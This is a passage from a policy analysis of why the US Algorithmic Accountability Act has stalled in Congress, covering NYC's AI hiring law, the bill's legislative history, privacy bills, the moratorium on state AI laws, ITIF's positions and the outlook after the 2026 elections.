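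The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general, so the law may work better now than when researchers studied it.

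Even without much enforcement, some employers stopped using the tools, as Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. Castro had predicted this kind of reaction to the Act in 2019. Dropping the tools would be a success for Local Law 144 if they were biased, but a failure if they were fair and the employers went back to biased recruiters. Data & Society's *Accountable Algorithmic Futures* (2019) describes a similar argument over the environmental impact statements that U.S. law has required since 1970. Critics call them costly and easy to avoid, while defenders reply that a developer who changes a project to avoid one may have removed the danger.

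New York's experience applies only partly to the Act. The Act would cover software that serves as "a basis" for a decision, so an employer could not avoid coverage by giving a recruiter the final say. Companies would report to the FTC instead of posting audits on their own websites, which would make the reports much easier to find. The FTC would still have trouble identifying a company that never reported. Companies could also do the assessments themselves, which would give them more freedom to reduce them to what Data & Society calls a "meaningless checklist".

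Penalties after the fact have a mixed record too. They can change behaviour even without an assessment law. MacCarthy recounts that Amazon tested an experimental hiring program, found that it rejected too many women, and abandoned it, aware of the legal risk. But lawsuits are slow. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after failing to get more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools. The judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, according to Dunham, but in June 2026 was still considering its liability under California law.

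Mobley had also applied often enough to suspect a pattern. The people in the pymetrics study submitted an average of 1.24 applications each through the platform, so few of them could have noticed one. Federal enforcement may be weakening as well. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that the main employment discrimination statute does not support action against policies solely because they have unequal effects. If agencies follow the memo, they will have less power over unintentional bias, which is the kind software is most likely to produce.

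None of these studies measured whether Local Law 144 made hiring fairer. The pymetrics data end in December 2022, seven months before the law took effect. Researchers could learn more from similar records for later years by comparing how the gaps between groups changed at employers inside and outside the city. They would also need to follow the employers that stopped using their tools, to see whom recruiters hired instead.

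## Why the bill has not advanced

Wyden and Clarke have introduced the Act in four consecutive Congresses. No version has left committee or had a Republican cosponsor.

| Version | Bill | Introduction | Committee | Cosponsors (all Democrats) | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | S. 1108 | 10 April 2019 | Senate Commerce | 1 | Referral to committee, same day |
| 2019 | H.R. 2231 | 10 April 2019 | House Energy and Commerce | 31 | Referral to subcommittee, 11 April 2019 |
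| 2022 | S. 3572 | 3 February 2022 | Senate Commerce | 9 | Referral to committee, same day |
| 2022 | H.R. 6580 | 3 February 2022 | House Energy and Commerce | 38 or 39 | Referral to subcommittee, 4 February 2022 |
| 2023 | S. 2892 | 21 September 2023 | Senate Commerce | 11 | Referral to committee, same day |
| 2023 | H.R. 5628 | 21 September 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | 15 | Referral to subcommittee, 22 September 2023 |
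| 2025 | S. 2164 | 25 June 2025 | Senate Commerce | 7 | Referral to committee, same day |
| 2025 | H.R. 5511 | 19 September 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | 30 | Referral to committee, same day |

LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists 40 sponsors for the 2022 House bill, including Clarke, while ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists 39, also including her. Neither tracker lists a committee or floor vote on any version of the bill. The trackers are less reliable for hearings, because a subcommittee can discuss several bills at one hearing without changing any bill's status.

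Support among Democrats has not grown steadily either. Clarke had 31 cosponsors in 2019, 15 in 2023, and has 30 now. Wyden has lost four since 2023: Bob Casey, who was defeated in the 2024 election, and Gary Peters, Tammy Baldwin and Sheldon Whitehouse, who have not signed the new bill.

LegiScan listed the Senate bill as still in committee in early September 2026, and the House bill was also in committee at the end of August. Both bills will expire if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Congress is very unlikely to pass either one before then. Wyden and Clarke could reintroduce the Act, but they would have to start over with new bill numbers and a new list of cosponsors.

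### Party control

Congress passes only a few of every hundred bills introduced, so a bill that stays in committee needs no special explanation. The Act also had poor prospects in most of these years because Republicans controlled the Senate in 2019 and 2020, the House in 2023 and 2024, and both chambers in 2025 and 2026.

Party control does not fully explain why the bill stalled. Democrats ran the House when Clarke introduced the first bill, and Clarke was vice chair of the committee that received it, as Wyden mentioned in the Congressional Record. House Democrats may have seen little point in spending time on a bill that a Republican Senate would ignore.

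The bill's best opportunity came in 2022, when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. But each party had 50 senators, and the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills. Wyden had no Republican support and would have needed ten Republican votes.

The bill also lacked the public backing of Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee from 2021 until the start of 2025. A chair largely decides which bills a committee takes up, and Cantwell is not on LegiScan's list of sponsors for the 2023 bill. Her own privacy bill, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, would also have required impact assessments for some algorithms, which suggests that she did not object to them but preferred to deal with the subject as part of a general privacy law.

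### The privacy bill that got further

House leaders of both parties took the same approach in the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, a general privacy bill from Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican. One section required the largest holders of personal data to assess algorithms that posed a consequential risk of harm and to send the assessments to the FTC. The committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July, five months after Clarke's bill went to one of its subcommittees.

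Nearly every Republican on the committee voted for a privacy bill that required impact assessments. The requirement was narrower than the Act's because it applied only to companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and large holdings of data. An employer with $60 million in revenue would have to assess its hiring software under the Act, but not under the privacy bill. Republicans also stood to gain something in return, because the bill would have displaced many state privacy laws.

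This displacement of state law, called preemption, was a large part of why the privacy bill stalled. Both committee votes against it came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, whose state has a strong privacy law. Barragán went on to cosponsor the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2023 and 2025, so she probably did not object to the assessments. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and also a Californian, said in September 2022 that the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. Cantwell thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The full House never voted on the bill, and it died in January 2023.

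A second attempt, the draft American Privacy Rights Act, included impact assessments when Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers agreed on it in April 2024. By June, the House version had dropped both the assessments and the civil rights protections in an effort to win over Republicans. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, House Republican leaders still objected, and the committee cancelled its vote.

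Together these bills suggest that some Republicans would accept assessments in exchange for limits on state law, though by 2024 even that deal had become difficult. The Algorithmic Accountability Act doesn't offer those limits. The 2025 Senate bill does not preempt state or local laws, according to a summary by the tracker BillTrack50 (2025). Leaving those laws in place avoids the fight with California, but it also removes the main reason companies and many Republicans might have to support a federal law.

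### Industry did not speak with one voice

One of the technology industry's main trade groups endorsed the Act's central idea, which makes it less likely that technology companies blocked the bill. On the day that Wyden and Clarke introduced the 2022 version, BSA, which represents business software companies, agreed that all organisations that develop or use high-risk AI systems "should be required to perform impact assessments" (BSA, 2022). BSA had already published its own method for doing them.

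That put BSA closer to the sponsors than to ITIF on the main question, because New's amendment would have made assessments voluntary. Microsoft belongs to BSA and is also on ITIF's current list of donors, so a company's support for a group does not reliably indicate the group's position.

BSA qualified its support, saying the bill's mechanics needed "fine tuning" so that the law clearly targeted high-risk systems and sensibly divided responsibility between the companies that develop software and those that use it. The division of responsibility matters a lot to BSA's members because many of them sell software to other businesses, and the 2022 version had just extended the Act to suppliers. A trade group can also easily endorse a principle while opposing each detailed version of it. BSA's statement is good evidence that the industry did not uniformly reject mandatory assessments, but it does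 not show whether BSA would have supported the bill in a vote.

### State laws and ITIF's position in 2025 and 2026

While the Act sat in committee, the federal debate shifted to whether states should be able to regulate AI at all. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate version would have made states choose between enforcing their AI consumer protections and accepting federal broadband funds.

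The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, on an amendment from Cantwell and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. Opinion was less one-sided than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear.

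Castro called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules would raise costs and cause confusion, and that a moratorium would give Congress the space to write one consistent framework without ending oversight. He wanted Congress to take up the proposal again as a separate bill.

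Complying with overlapping laws would add to companies' costs. If the $60 million employer described earlier hires in New York City, it already needs a yearly independent audit of its hiring software under Local Law 144. If the Act passed, the employer would also have to conduct its own assessment and report to the FTC. It could reuse some of the test results, but it would answer to two regulators with different definitions and deadlines, and each additional state with its own law would add to the work. ITIF has not made this objection to the Act itself, but it follows directly from what Castro said about state laws.

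Castro's claim about giving Congress space is less convincing. In the six years since the first version of the Act, Congress had not passed that bill or either of the broader privacy bills. Conflicting state laws are also one of the main reasons companies want a federal law. If Congress suspended the state laws first, companies would already have most of what they wanted and less reason to help pass a replacement. A ten-year pause could then have left people with no rules specific to automated decisions, only general laws such as those against discrimination.

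In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order, which the Center for Data Innovation welcomed for its message on fragmented state laws. On 20 March 2026 the administration published a framework asking Congress for a law that would preempt state AI laws. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists children's online safety, intellectual property and workers' AI skills among the framework's subjects. The framework also asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The Center's response, ITIF's *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026), endorsed the framework.

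The Act would fit badly into this framework. It might technically meet the request about rulemaking bodies because it would use an existing agency, the FTC, but it would give that agency a new bureau and many new rules to write. It would also leave every state law in place.

However, ITIF does not support every bill that would limit state laws. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own draft federal bill that same month. Its full title includes a pledge to eliminate "regulatory interstate chaos". In *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins called it the most comprehensive federal AI bill proposed so far. Writing for the Center in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point* (2026), Omaar dismissed it as "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech".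 Omaar objected to its provisions on liability, content and the duties of online platforms, and defended an American approach that is "permissive by default, targeted where necessary".

The Center therefore seems to want one national set of rules only if they are light. Its rejection of Blackburn's draft also shows that it resists broad AI regulation from Republicans as well as Democrats.

### Prospects after the 2026 elections

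Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). From January they will control the committees where the Act has been pending since 2025, so a new version could well get further than any before it.

The bill would need Republican votes to become law, and it has never had a Republican cosponsor. With 54 Democratic senators, the sponsors would need six Republicans to end debate. They would then face a president whose administration prefers light regulation, an obstacle that Londono (2026) stresses in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and all the Democrats supported the override, the sponsors would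 need 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives.

The Act also has newer competitors. In July 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, announced a package of bills covering biased algorithms, data centres, chatbots and workplace surveillance (Stan, 2026, *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*). In September, two Democrats and two Republicans proposed disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, which the FTC would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). One of the Democrats, Brian Schatz, also cosponsors the Act.

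The September bill comes closest to a bipartisan revival of the Act's method, because it would impose new duties on companies and have the FTC enforce them. But it targets AI companies, whereas most of the work the Act requires would fall on banks, employers, landlords and others that use software to make decisions about people. An applicant whom a program wrongly rejects might learn little from the model developer's disclosures.

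In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Castro expects the new Congress to choose between two kinds of alliance. One is between progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to curb large technology companies and slow AI development. The other is between "pragmatic" members of both parties who want to speed up AI adoption. Castro's use of "pragmatic" strongly suggests that he prefers the second. The Act doesn't fit neatly with either, since Wyden said in 2019 that he did not want to hinder companies from adopting algorithms.

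### Did ITIF's opposition make a difference?

The Act had no Republican cosponsors and would probably have failed in these Congresses whatever ITIF wrote, so its failure does not show that ITIF stopped it. New's detailed critique appeared in September 2019, five months after the last recorded action on either of that year's bills. It might have made a committee less willing to take the bill up again, but the bill had largely stalled by then.

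ITIF also seems to have been quiet about the Act in 2022, when the bill had its best chance. ITIF's tracker, Omaar's *AI Legislation in 2019*, describes the first version neutrally and leaves out the Center's criticism.

A better case for ITIF's influence is that the sponsors changed the bill in some of the ways New had asked for, narrowing the uses that needed an assessment and making some results public. But other critics wanted some of the same changes. Kaminski and Selbst, for example, had called for more disclosure. It is therefore hard to tell from the revised text whether the sponsors were listening to ITIF, its opponents or both.

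The moratorium vote is a more direct test of ITIF's influence in Congress, and the Senate rejected ITIF's position almost unanimously. The White House adopted the preemption that ITIF favoured, but many technology companies were also asking for it. Showing that ITIF contributed to the Act's failure would require more specific evidence, such as a committee member citing New's argument as a reason for not acting, or the sponsors' staff explaining why they rewrote the bill.
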